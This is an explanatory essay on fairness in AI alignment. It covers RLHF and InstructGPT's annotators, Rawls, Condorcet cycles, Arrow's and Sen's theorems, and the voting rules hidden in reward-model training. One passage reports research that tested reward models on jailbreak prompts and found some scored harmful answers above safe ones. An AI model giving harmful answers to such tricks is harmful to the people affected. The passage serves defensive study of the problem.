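# Can an alignment process be fair if no model can satisfy everyone's preferences?

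## Where the question comes from

Alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as people want it to. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do most of the work of aligning them. Their staff decide how a model should answer a medical question, how blunt it should be, whether it should offer an opinion on abortion and what it should refuse to do, and they train the model accordingly. The alignment process includes every step in deciding how a model should behave and training it to do so. People disagree about many of these decisions, so a model shared by millions of people cannot satisfy all their preferences. They also disagree about whether the process can still be fair.

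OpenAI's own researchers raised this difficulty early on. In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) described InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions and a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Most of the paper reports how well the training worked. Annotators, whom OpenAI paid to judge responses, preferred those of the largest InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size about 85 per cent of the time. But in a short discussion headed "Who are we aligning to?", the researchers wrote that they did not claim to have found the right people to supply the preferences. They listed the groups with an interest in how the model behaves: the organisation that trains it, the customers who build products on it, the end users of those products, and the wider population it may affect.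 The interests of these groups can conflict. In the paper's example, a customer may want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, while those people may not want to be kept there.

The discussion contains three claims. The first is that nobody can train a system "aligned to everyone's preferences at once". If some parents want a chatbot to decline questions about drugs from teenagers and others want it to answer frankly, any default will disappoint somebody. The second is that nobody can train a system whose trade-offs everyone would endorse. This claim is stronger, because people can endorse a compromise that gives them less than they wanted. The third is that a fair, transparent and accountable alignment process is hard to design.

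Ouyang and colleagues thus said that satisfying everyone or winning everyone's endorsement is impossible, but that designing a fair process is only difficult. They did not prove the impossibility; the formal results come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of methods for turning many people's preferences into one decision. They wrote that one of the biggest open questions was how to design a transparent process that represents the people affected and reaches "broad consensus amongst many groups", which is a weaker requirement than unanimity.

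### How human judgement gets into a model

OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). GPT-3 had learned only to continue text like that found on the internet, not to do what a user asks. So annotators first wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those responses on about 13,000 prompts.

Then came the comparisons. For each of some 33,000 prompts, annotators saw between four and nine responses and ranked them. From the rankings the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, its score. Training adjusts the scores until the gap between two of them matches, as nearly as possible, the odds that an annotator would prefer one response to the other:

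P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two responses have equal scores, the formula predicts that annotators are equally likely to choose either one. If one response scores two points higher, the formula predicts that they would choose it about 88 per cent of the time. The formula uses only the scores, which depend on the prompt and the response but not on who is judging.

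In the last stage, the language model wrote responses to about 31,000 customer prompts, and the reward model scored them in place of human annotators. A learning algorithm then made high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for differing too much from the model from the imitation stage.

Developers now also train models to follow a specification, a document that describes how a model should behave. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its own a constitution. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the Model Spec as covering conflicting instructions, risky situations, sensitive topics and default behaviours, which are what a model does when neither the user nor the business customer has asked for something else. A developer can give such a document to annotators as a guide, or have another model use it to judge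 which of two responses fits the text better. The developer then uses that model's judgements in training much as it used annotators' rankings.

A specification puts some of the trade-offs in writing. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI acknowledges that its objectives can conflict and handles these conflicts with a "chain of command" that ranks instructions by their source. Someone who objects to a rule can point to the sentence that states it, which isn't possible with a reward model's scores. But somebody still has to write the rules, and a model may not follow them. Guo and Wolfe call the document a north star that OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems towards.

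### The people behind InstructGPT

The InstructGPT paper, by Ouyang and colleagues, records in some detail who made which choices. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the labour platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It chose them partly by how well their judgements matched the researchers', with a soft cut-off of 75 per cent agreement both for flagging sensitive text and for comparing responses. This favoured people who already agreed with the researchers. For legal reasons the company could not hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. Nineteen annotators later answered a survey about themselves. About 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American. Roughly three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and all had finished high school.

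Even in this selected group, annotators agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, where choosing at random would give 50. Much of the disagreement was probably over matters such as which of two short stories was better, rather than over moral questions. Writing and brainstorming tasks made up more than half of the prompts, and only about 8 per cent of the reward model's training prompts asked for opinionated content and about 1 per cent for a moral judgement. The agreement rate therefore does not show how much the same people would have disagreed on a contested question of value. The training data could not show this either, because most comparisons went to a single annotator to save money, leaving no record of where a second person would have chosen differently.

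Ouyang and colleagues noted that collecting several judgements on each example would help to show where annotators disagree and where one model is unlikely to suit them all. They added that the average preference may be the wrong target, because when text mostly affects a minority group, a developer might want to give more weight to annotators from that group.

They also checked whether the model suited only the people who had trained it. A separate set of annotators, who had produced no training data and taken no screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group. In another experiment, the researchers divided the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. Accuracy in predicting preferences fell only from 72.4 per cent within the training groups to 69.6 per cent outside them. The preferences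 were therefore not the quirks of a few individuals, but the tests don't show much more than that. Both sets of annotators came from the same two suppliers, and GPT-3 often failed to attempt the task at all, so it was easy to improve on and people with quite different values could agree that InstructGPT was better.

The researchers also made choices when they wrote the instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness while collecting the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A few lines in the instructions set this order, which matters whenever a user asks for something harmful.

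Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Empty Signifier Problem* that the question of which values to align a model to becomes, in practice, a question of who picks the qualities that matter and who interprets them. They contrast two ways of instructing annotators. Prescriptive instructions fix one meaning for a word such as "harmless", so an annotator who disagrees is counted as mistaken. Descriptive instructions let each annotator decide what the word means, so disagreement becomes information about how people differ. Either can be right for a given purpose. For example, a platform that enforces a single hate-speech policy needs prescriptive instructions. But in choosing between them, a developer decides whether to treat a minority judgement as an error.

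Customers also shaped the model by supplying most of the prompts in the comparison data and all the prompts in the final stage. More than 96 per cent of the data was in English. For most of the project, OpenAI took its customers from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees, which biased the group towards those employees' networks. The annotators had to guess what a customer wanted and could not see where a response would be used.

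Everyone else was left out of the process. For example, a tenant has a stake in how a model handles her landlord's request to draft an eviction letter, but she didn't write any of the prompts or rank any of the responses. In RLHF as OpenAI practised it, the interests of such people could influence the model only to the extent that an annotator considered them.

### What "fair" could mean

Both the outcome of an alignment process and the procedure that produces it can be fair or unfair. An outcome is fair if the benefits and burdens of a model's behaviour fall where they should, by some standard such as equality or need. A procedure is fair if it treats people properly while the decision is being made, for instance by hearing them and applying the same rules to all. One can be fair without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* gives the example of a coin toss, which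 is a fair way to choose which team starts a game although neither team has any claim to start. And a procedure that reaches the right result can still wrong people by giving them no proper chance to make their case or by forcing them to disclose something humiliating.

Legitimacy is the right of a decision-maker to settle a matter for people who disagree with the result. It is separate from fairness of either sort. A legitimate parliament can pass an unfair tax, and a stranger has no right to divide your inheritance, however fairly they do it. Political philosophers have worked out the idea mainly for states. The American philosopher John Rawls asked when political power is used legitimately in a democracy whose citizens hold diverse worldviews, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*. An AI company is not a state, and how much of the standard for states applies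 to it is open to argument.

Accountability means that decision-makers must give reasons, that others can challenge them, and that they can be made to change course. Disclosure alone is not enough. The InstructGPT researchers published their annotators' backgrounds and their own instructions, which let outsiders criticise the process but gave nobody the power to change it.

How far a fair procedure can make its outcome fair depends on the kind of procedure. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999) distinguishes three kinds.

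- **Perfect procedural justice.** Several people want to share a cake, and an equal division is the fair one. They let one person cut and take the last piece. The cutter, who wants as much as possible, cuts equal slices. There is a standard for the right result that does not depend on the procedure, and the procedure is sure to meet it.
- **Imperfect procedural justice.** A criminal trial should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. That standard, too, is independent of the trial, but no set of rules meets it every time. A court can follow the law carefully and convict an innocent man.
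- **Pure procedural justice.** People who make a series of fair bets, voluntarily and without cheating, end the evening with different sums of money. No standard exists for who ought to have won. The final distribution is fair, whatever it is, because it came out of fair bets.

According to the entry *Procedural justice* in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon* (2015), the procedures in the cake and trial examples are just because of the outcomes they produce, whereas the outcome of the gamble is just because of the procedure that produced it.

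To be perfect in Rawls's sense, an alignment process would need an agreed standard for the right model and a method certain to produce it. If the standard is that the model satisfies everyone, no such method exists, according to the InstructGPT paper. Rawls's example is dividing a cake, but a default behaviour shared by all users can't be divided among them.

Parts of the process do resemble a trial, because the developer has a known target and can get better at hitting it, even if it sometimes misses. For example, OpenAI's instructions told annotators that no response should contain falsehoods, such as the claim that Hillary Clinton has served time in prison. Whether she has doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, and people can count how often a model gets such facts wrong. The same goes for whether a model follows a published specification.

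The gamble seems the closest comparison for contested defaults, where reasonable people want different things and no fact settles the matter. It is also the most hopeful one for anyone who wants a fair process without unanimity, since losing a fair bet is not in itself grounds for complaint. But Rawls attached conditions that are hard to meet. The players must join freely and under fair background conditions, and the tenant with the eviction letter never chose to take part. The procedure must also actually be carried out. Rawls argued that an outcome is not fair just because a fair procedure could have led to it, since fair bets could have produced almost any distribution of money. A company therefore cannot defend its defaults by saying that a properly run public vote might have produced them. When he applied the idea to society at large, Rawls also suggested that a fair procedure vindicates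 its results only within a certain range. An alignment process built this way would use independent standards to set what no model may do and a fair procedure to choose among the remaining options, though people would still argue over where the limits lie.

So a process is not unfair just because some people must lose. But this leaves open how to justify the decision to them, beyond saying "somebody had to decide", and writers on alignment have given four answers. Some look for a good aggregation rule, a defensible method of turning many people's preferences into one decision. Others ask for principles backed by reasons that everyone could accept, even those who would have preferred something else. A third group cares most about who decides, and argues over whether that should be the public, experts or the developer. A fourth suggests offering several models, or one with several settings,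 instead of one model for everybody. The InstructGPT paper also raises this possibility.

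## Why no single model can satisfy everyone

Suppose a seventeen-year-old asks an AI model how to reduce the risks of taking ecstasy at a festival. One parent wants the model to answer, because some teenagers will take the drug anyway and the advice could keep them safe. Another parent wants it to refuse. The model either gives the information or withholds it, so it must disappoint one of them.

The argument assumes that both parents care about the same response. If each cared only about their own child, and the model could tell the families apart, it could answer one child and refuse the other. The conflict returns when people care how the model treats everybody's children, or when a response affects someone outside the conversation, as the landlord's eviction letter affects his tenant. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) observe in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social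 Choice Structure of Alignment* that AI systems increasingly take actions that affect more than one person, and that some disagreement about how they should behave is inevitable.

### Disagreement about the compromise

A parent who wants a model to refuse a question might still accept an answer that comes with a warning and a helpline number. So the InstructGPT researchers' stronger claim, that no trade-off would win everyone's endorsement, holds only if people also disagree about which compromise is reasonable.

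People's preferences about how a model should answer often conflict. Two people can agree on how many teenagers an answer would protect and how many it would encourage, and still disagree about whether the model should give it, because one cares more about preventing deaths and the other about not helping anyone to break the law. The model's response may also affect them differently. A warning takes a nurse a few seconds to read, while a refusal does far more harm to a teenager who has nobody else to ask. A compromise can seem minor to the person proposing it because the burden falls on somebody else.

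People also disagree about which response is a fair compromise. Answering with a warning seems like one to someone who respects the arguments for both answering and refusing, but not to a parent who thinks that giving any advice makes the company complicit, because the model still gives the advice. The developer can't avoid the dispute by having the model refuse, because some people reject that trade-off too.

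It is almost certain that no trade-off will win everyone's endorsement, because a chatbot has millions of users and a single dissenter is enough to break unanimity. This is a prediction about people, since it is logically possible for everyone to endorse the same trade-off, and a small group with similar values might do so.

### A majority against every response

Doing what most people want isn't always possible either, because whichever option a developer picks, a majority may prefer another. The French mathematician Condorcet discovered this problem in 1785. Suppose the model can answer the teenager directly (A), answer with a warning (B) or refuse (C), and the public consists of three groups of equal size.

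| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A: answer directly | B: answer with a warning | C: refuse |
| Group 2 | B: answer with a warning | C: refuse | A: answer directly |
| Group 3 | C: refuse | A: answer directly | B: answer with a warning |

Group 1 wants a direct answer. Group 2 wants an answer with a warning, and prefers a refusal to a direct answer. Group 3 wants a refusal, but prefers a direct answer to one with a warning, perhaps because it thinks a warning makes the advice look medically approved.

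Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Whichever response the developer chooses, two thirds of the public prefer the same alternative. If the developer switches to it, a different two thirds will want another switch. This is a Condorcet cycle, in which the majority preferences are inconsistent even though each person's ranking is consistent.

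If the developer holds two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option in the second, the order of the votes decides the result. Starting with A against B leads to C, starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with A against C leads to B. Whoever sets the order can pick the winner, even though every vote counts equally.

A reward model cannot represent a cycle either, because it gives each response a single score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with the same two-thirds majorities. Under the formula that RLHF uses, those majorities mean that A should score about 0.69 higher than B, and B about 0.69 higher than C. That puts A about 1.39 above C, so the formula predicts that 80 per cent of annotators prefer A to C, when only a third do. If annotators compare each pair equally often,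 the closest fit gives all three responses the same score, as if nobody had any preference between them.

### How likely cycles are

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that a reward model can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycles. They also simulated dividing a population among the six possible rankings of three responses, treating every division as equally likely, and found that about 6 per cent of divisions produced a cycle.

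With at least three annotators, the probability of a cycle among the responses approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The theorem is about adding responses, although Dong and colleagues describe it as a result about a growing pool of annotators. Adding annotators can make cycles rarer. If the responses are fixed and some have more general appeal than others, then under Liu and colleagues' assumptions, a large enough pool of annotators will almost certainly favour the more appealing response in every pair, which rules out a cycle.

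These assumptions are strong. Each annotator's ranking covers all the responses, has no ties, and is random and independent of everyone else's. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely. A more general version, the Luce model, gives each response a weight. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay within fixed limits however many responses there are, so no response can be overwhelmingly better than the rest.

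Liu and colleagues acknowledge that assuming all rankings are equally likely can be unrealistic. The Luce model is more flexible, but all annotators' rankings are still drawn using the same weights, so their differences are random variation around a shared pattern. That doesn't describe the differences between parents with settled, opposite views about drugs.

A cycle among thousands of responses may also be harmless, since three paraphrases of the same refusal could form one. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle but majorities prefer a fourth to each of them, so a developer could still follow the majority. They also prove that such a winner becomes less likely as the number of responses grows. With three annotators, the probability falls roughly as one over the square root of that number. A language model can produce almost unlimited responses to a prompt,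 so there is good reason to doubt that a single score can capture every majority preference. But the theorem gives no estimate of how often a real dispute, such as the one about the teenager's question, has no majority winner.

### Arrow's theorem

A developer can avoid cycles by using an aggregation rule that counts only first choices, or one that gives points for each place in a ranking. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule for turning everyone's rankings of the options into one group ranking could meet a short list of conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives these conditions in their now standard form.

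- The rule must work for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It must always put the options in a consistent order from best to worse, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking must do so too. This is the Pareto condition.
- There must be no "dictator", a person whose strict preferences the group's ranking matches in every case.
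- The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and not on where they place a third. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that no rule can satisfy all five conditions when there are more than two options. Voting on pairs fails the second condition, as the teenager's question shows. Counting first choices fails the fifth, because a new option can take votes from a similar one and cause a rival to win.

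Not all of the conditions are tests of fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow regarded them as value judgements and recognised that it is sometimes undesirable to satisfy them all. Even the ban on dictators can be too strict. The encyclopedia gives the example of a committee of three in which one member, Zelig, always adopts the preferences of whoever sits closest to him. Zelig is in every majority, so he counts as a dictator in Arrow's sense, even though he only copies others and the committee decides by ordinary majority vote.

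### Relaxing Arrow's assumptions

Arrow's result depends on using rankings alone, which do not distinguish a parent who mildly prefers a refusal from one who is desperate for it. He left out the strength of preferences because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. But suppose a developer could measure it on a common scale from 0 to 10, and that the three groups gave these scores:

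| | A: answer directly | B: answer with a warning | C: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Group 3 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 23 | 12 |

The groups rank the responses as before, but B has the highest total, and totals can't form a cycle. *The Possibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1971) attributes Arrow's result to the exclusion of intensities, but adds that including them requires some comparison between people. Adding the groups' scores, for example, requires a 10 from one group to mean the same as a 10 from another.

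If the strengths of different people's preferences can be compared, a developer has many more rules to choose from. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that each person's preferences depend on measurable features of a response, and show how to find the model that maximises a weighted sum of everyone's welfare. The developer can add limits, such as a cap on the harm to any individual or group. But somebody has to choose the weights and caps, and people can gain by exaggerating. If group 1 claimed to value B at 0 instead of 9, B's total would fall to 14 and group 1's favourite, A, would win. Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse one remedy that counts only which way each person would decide each question, but this again discards how strongly people feel.

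A rule may not have to handle every possible combination of rankings either. Suppose everyone sees A, B and C as running from least to most cautious, and likes a response less the further it is from their favourite. Group 3 would then rank C first, B second and A last. Two thirds of the public would prefer B to A, and two thirds would prefer B to C, so B, the answer with a warning, would win. The economist Duncan Black called preferences with this shape single-peaked, and showed that majority voting never produces a cycle when everyone has them. The original rankings are not single-peaked, and Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no other ordering of the options would make them so. The middle option can't be anyone's last choice if preferences are single-peaked, and here each response is some group's last choice.

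Preferences about caution may often be single-peaked. But responses also differ in length, tone and political slant, and when people disagree about several of these at once, their preferences can form cycles again.

Giving up independence allows rules that award points by position, such as the Borda rule, but the result may then depend on which options are listed. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer a direct answer to a refusal. Add a second refusal, worded slightly worse, and give two points for a first choice and one for a second. The 60 per cent rank the answer first and the better refusal second, while the other 40 per cent rank the better refusal first and the answer last. For every hundred people, the answer gets 120 points and the better refusal gets 140. The refusal wins, though nobody has changed their mind about whether the model should answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026)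 note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this weakness matters especially for language models, which produce many near-copies of the same response.

Arrow's conditions are pass or fail, so a voting rule fails even if it breaks one only in rare cases. Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025) measured the size of these failures in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*. Using ballots from 1,070 Scottish local elections, they removed each candidate in turn and recorded how much the ranking of the others changed under five voting rules. The Borda rule was consistently the most stable and also scored highest for respecting majority preferences. These results may not carry over to chatbot responses, which can include dozens of near-identical options, unlike Scottish ballots. An and Du (2026) similarly argue in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that demanding guarantees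 for every case can exclude methods that work well on realistic data.

### Sen's liberal paradox

The economist Amartya Sen proved a different impossibility result, without using the independence condition. Majority decisions can be illiberal, for example if most of your neighbours dislike the colour of your walls and vote to change it. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) therefore considers rules that protect some individual choices. It shows that no rule can meet three conditions at once: it works for any preferences, it never chooses an option if everyone prefers another, and it lets at least two people each decide a private matter of their own.

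Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) describes Sen's example of two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of the novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude's first choice is that nobody reads the book, his second is to read it himself, and his last is that Lewd gets to enjoy it. Lewd's first choice is that Prude has to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is that nobody reads it.

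Suppose each man may decide whether he reads the book himself. Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so his right rules out his reading it. Lewd would rather read it than leave it unread, so his right rules out leaving it unread. Respecting both rights therefore leaves Lewd reading the book, even though both men would rather Prude read it.

The problem arises because each man cares more about what the other reads than about what he reads himself. It also requires the choices to be private. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) notes that Sen's condition is sensible for personal matters such as the colour of wallpaper, but would give at least two individuals dictatorial power over parts of a policy on state surveillance.

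No individual has an obvious right to set a chatbot's default answer to teenagers, and without such rights Sen's paradox does not arise. How bluntly the model speaks to one adult user is a more personal matter, like the choice of wallpaper, and a developer can leave it to the user. If other people have strong views about that user's choice, the developer may have to choose between respecting individual rights and satisfying a unanimous preference. Respecting the rights would not obviously be unfair to anyone.

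### Applying the theorems to RLHF

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied both theorems to RLHF, treating annotators as voters and the model's responses as candidates. He called a process democratic if it treats every annotator equally, and concluded from Arrow's theorem that there is no unique voting rule for aligning a model democratically. He concluded from Sen's theorem that a democratic process can build in the private ethical preferences of at most one annotator. He inferred that any model trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect.

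These conclusions don't follow from Arrow's theorem. Arrow proved that no rule meets all his conditions, but one rule may still be better than the rest, and developers may be able to agree on it. His conditions also don't require a rule to treat annotators equally, only that none of them be a dictator. Many rules, including a count of first choices, do treat every annotator alike. Mishra himself calls the ban on dictators a weak constraint and says that truly democratic procedures give everyone the same weight.

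Mishra also makes mistakes in his examples. In one, 30 per cent of annotators rank three responses 1, 2, 3, another 45 per cent rank them 2, 3, 1, and the remaining 25 per cent rank them 3, 1, 2. He reports that response 1 wins under plurality rule, which picks the response with the most first choices, but response 2 has the most, with 45 per cent. He also reports that response 2 wins under majority rule. No response does, because the majority preferences form another cycle, in which 55 per cent prefer 1 to 2, 75 per cent prefer 2 to 3, and 70 per cent prefer 3 to 1. His broader point still holds, because different rules can pick different winners from the same rankings. Here, eliminating response 3, which has the fewest first choices, and transferring its votes to response 1, those annotators' second choice, would make response 1 the winner.

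Mishra illustrates Sen's paradox with three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that its agenda is too complicated for either label (3). Annotator A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and annotator B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that individual rights favour 3 over 1 and 2 over 3, and that this clashes with the Pareto condition. There is no clash, because statement 2 violates neither right and B likes it best, so no alternative is preferred by both annotators. The paradox would arise only if B ranked the statements 1, 2, 3, which would mean that B most wanted the model to call the party fascist.

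Sen showed that any rule must break one of his conditions under some possible set of preferences. People's actual preferences may not be among those sets, and even if they are, the rule need not fail everybody, so the theorem doesn't support a conclusion about every user. Mishra's recommendation that developers disclose their voting rules has better support, since it relies only on the choice of rule being able to change the result.

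### Why an unfair process does not follow

If two people want incompatible responses, it follows almost trivially that no model can satisfy everyone. It is also almost certainly true that no trade-off will win everyone's endorsement, though this is an empirical claim. Arrow's and Sen's theorems apply to rules that must meet particular sets of conditions. None of these claims implies that an alignment process must be unfair, unless fairness requires satisfying everyone, winning everyone's endorsement or meeting every one of those conditions.

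There is little reason to accept any of those requirements. People can lose without being treated unfairly, even if they object to the result, as with Rawls's fair bets. Arrow's independence condition limits what information a rule may use, and a rule can violate it while giving every person's ranking the same weight. In the dispute over the teenager's question, a lottery with equal chances for the three responses would treat the three groups identically, although two thirds of the public would prefer a different response from the one it picked.

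The theorems weaken one defence a developer might offer, that it simply did what the public wanted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some writers follow the political scientist William Riker in concluding from Arrow's theorem that democracy, understood as government by the will of the people, is an incoherent illusion. Others reply that nobody can reasonably demand all of Arrow's conditions. Even on the second view, if two reasonable rules pick different responses from the same rankings, a developer can't justify its choice by the rankings alone and must also explain why it used one rule rather than the other.

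## How preference training settles disagreement without saying so

Developers who use RLHF rarely state a rule for aggregating preferences, but their training applies one. The formula that turns annotators' comparisons into scores comes from statistics, where it is used to estimate quality from noisy judgements. It therefore treats disagreement between annotators as error in judging the same underlying quality. Even when annotators disagree because they want different things, training produces a single ranking, which under ideal conditions is the one the Borda rule would give.

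### The voting rule inside the formula

The formula that OpenAI used for InstructGPT is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If r(y) is the score of response y and σ(x) stands for the logistic function 1 / (1 + e^−x), the predicted chance that an annotator prefers y to z is σ(r(y) − r(z)). Training reduces a total penalty, the loss, to which each comparison adds

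log(1 + e^−(r(preferred response) − r(rejected response)))

A comparison adds about 0.13 to the loss if the preferred response scores two points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the preferred response scores two points lower. When annotators disagree about a pair, their comparisons push the difference between the two scores in opposite directions.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the responses' scores end up in the same order as their average win rates. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics to the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results. The short proof starts with one prompt and a fixed list of responses, and assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often.

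As r(y) rises, each rival z changes the loss at a rate equal to the predicted share of annotators who prefer y to z, minus the actual share. At the lowest possible loss these differences must cancel out, because otherwise a small change to r(y) would reduce the loss further. So for every response y,

sum over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum over rivals z of the actual share preferring y to z

Dividing both sides by the number of rivals shows that the model's average predicted win rate for y equals y's actual average win rate. The predictions for particular pairs may still be wrong.

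Counting each response as tying with itself adds one half to both sides. The left-hand side then depends on y only through its score and rises with that score, so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. The Borda rule gives a response one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it, so it puts the responses in the same order as average win rates do.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't affect the order, because otherwise the loss would keep falling as the score of an unbeaten response grew. In practice, annotators compare a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, and one network has to score every response to every prompt, so a real reward model can rank responses differently from the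 Borda count.

### How a second choice can win

Suppose 100 annotators judge three replies to the teenager's question about ecstasy: a direct answer (A), an answer with a warning (B) and a refusal (C). Fifty-five rank the replies A, B, C, and the other forty-five B, C, A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: answer directly | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
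| B: answer with a warning | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C: refuse | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

B gets the highest score, although A beats each of its rivals by 55 to 45 and is the first choice of most annotators. The best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. The formula uses these scores to predict that 63 per cent of annotators prefer B to A, when only 45 per cent do, and that 82 per cent prefer B to C, when all of them do. Both predictions are wrong, but their average, 72.5 per cent, matches the average of the actual shares.

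If the annotators had not seen a refusal, A would have won by 55 to 45. The result breaks Arrow's independence condition, as Borda results can, and it depends on which responses the annotators saw. A language model usually writes those responses, so its behavior before preference training, such as how often it refuses, can affect which response wins.

The last stage of training can make a model almost always give one answer over another, even if that answer scored only slightly higher. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues describe, the trained model's odds of giving B instead of A are its original odds multiplied by e^(β × the gap in scores). β is larger when the developer lets the model move further from its starting point. If the model was originally equally likely to give A or B, a gap of 0.53 makes B 1.7 times as likely as A when β is 1, and about 200 times as likely when β is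 10. When β is 10, a user who prefers A almost never sees it, even though most of the annotators also preferred A.

### What the rule favours

The Borda rule favours responses that are acceptable to many people over responses that some love and others hate. This can be a good reason to choose B, since nobody ranks it last, whereas forty-five annotators rank A last. The fifty-five who wanted a direct answer get their second choice instead of their first. Halpern and colleagues also report the classic criticism of the rule, that it rewards blandness and holds back distinctive options.

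Siththaranjan and colleagues showed the effect in a simulation. Each option had a number between 0 and 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its number. For options from 0.8 upwards, half the people valued the option at twice its number and half valued it at zero. The average value still equalled the number, so these divisive options were the best on average. But half the people put them at the bottom, so they won only about half of their comparisons, while an option just below 0.8 won nearly nine in ten. The learned scores closely followed the win rates rather than the average values.

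People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the fifty-five annotators who favour A pretended to like B, the warning, least, B's average win rate would fall to 45 per cent and C's would rise to 50. A would then win with 55. An annotator who sees a few pairs out of thousands could hardly do this alone, but an organised group might.

The disagreement can come from the developer's instructions as well as from the annotators' values. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged half of the pairs of responses by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness judgements scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52 per cent of the jailbreaks, compared with 4 per cent for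 one trained only on harmlessness and 25 per cent for one trained on both. The combined training data did not record which instruction each judgement followed, so training gave the two aims relative weights that nobody had chosen.

They then trained reward models that give each response a range of possible scores, which is wide where judgements conflict. Ranking responses by the bottom of the range cut the jailbreak figure to 13 per cent in the better of two versions, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell by only two percentage points. A developer could also use the ranges to find responses people disagree about, which a single score hides.

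### Taking a majority vote first

Some developers collect several judgements on each pair and train only on the majority verdict. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects do this, treating minority judgements as noise. This changes the voting rule, even though it looks like routine data cleaning.

In the ecstasy example, the cleaned data would record that A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, as if all 100 annotators had ranked the replies A, B, C. Training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so the model learns to answer directly, and 45 annotators get their last choice. A majority of 55 to 45 counts the same as one of 99 to 1.

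Neither rule is obviously the fair one. Someone who thinks a majority should get its way will prefer the Copeland result, and someone who wants to avoid imposing anyone's last choice will prefer the Borda result. But a developer could describe either process as "training on human preferences", and a reader could not tell from that which reply would win.

### Overruling a unanimous preference

If every annotator prefers one response to another, both rules rank it higher, as long as each response can have any score. Real reward models must also score responses that nobody has compared, so they calculate scores from features of the text, which limits the scores they can give. The simplest kind, a linear reward model, uses a weighted sum of the features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a linear reward model can fit the data as well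 as possible and still rank a response below one that everybody likes less.

A simplified version of their construction shows how. Suppose that responses differ only in detail and warmth, and that annotators compare three of them.

| | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 0 | 0 |

Response X has one more unit of detail than Y, which has one more unit of both detail and warmth than Z. Sixty per cent of annotators like both qualities but care three times as much about warmth, so they rank the responses X, Y, Z. The other forty per cent want as little detail as possible and rank them Z, Y, X. The average win rates are 60, 50 and 40 per cent, and the best-fitting scores are equally spaced. Since X and Y differ only in detail, while Y and Z differ in both detail and warmth, the score gaps can be equal only if warmth has zero weight. The fitted model therefore rewards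 detail but not warmth.

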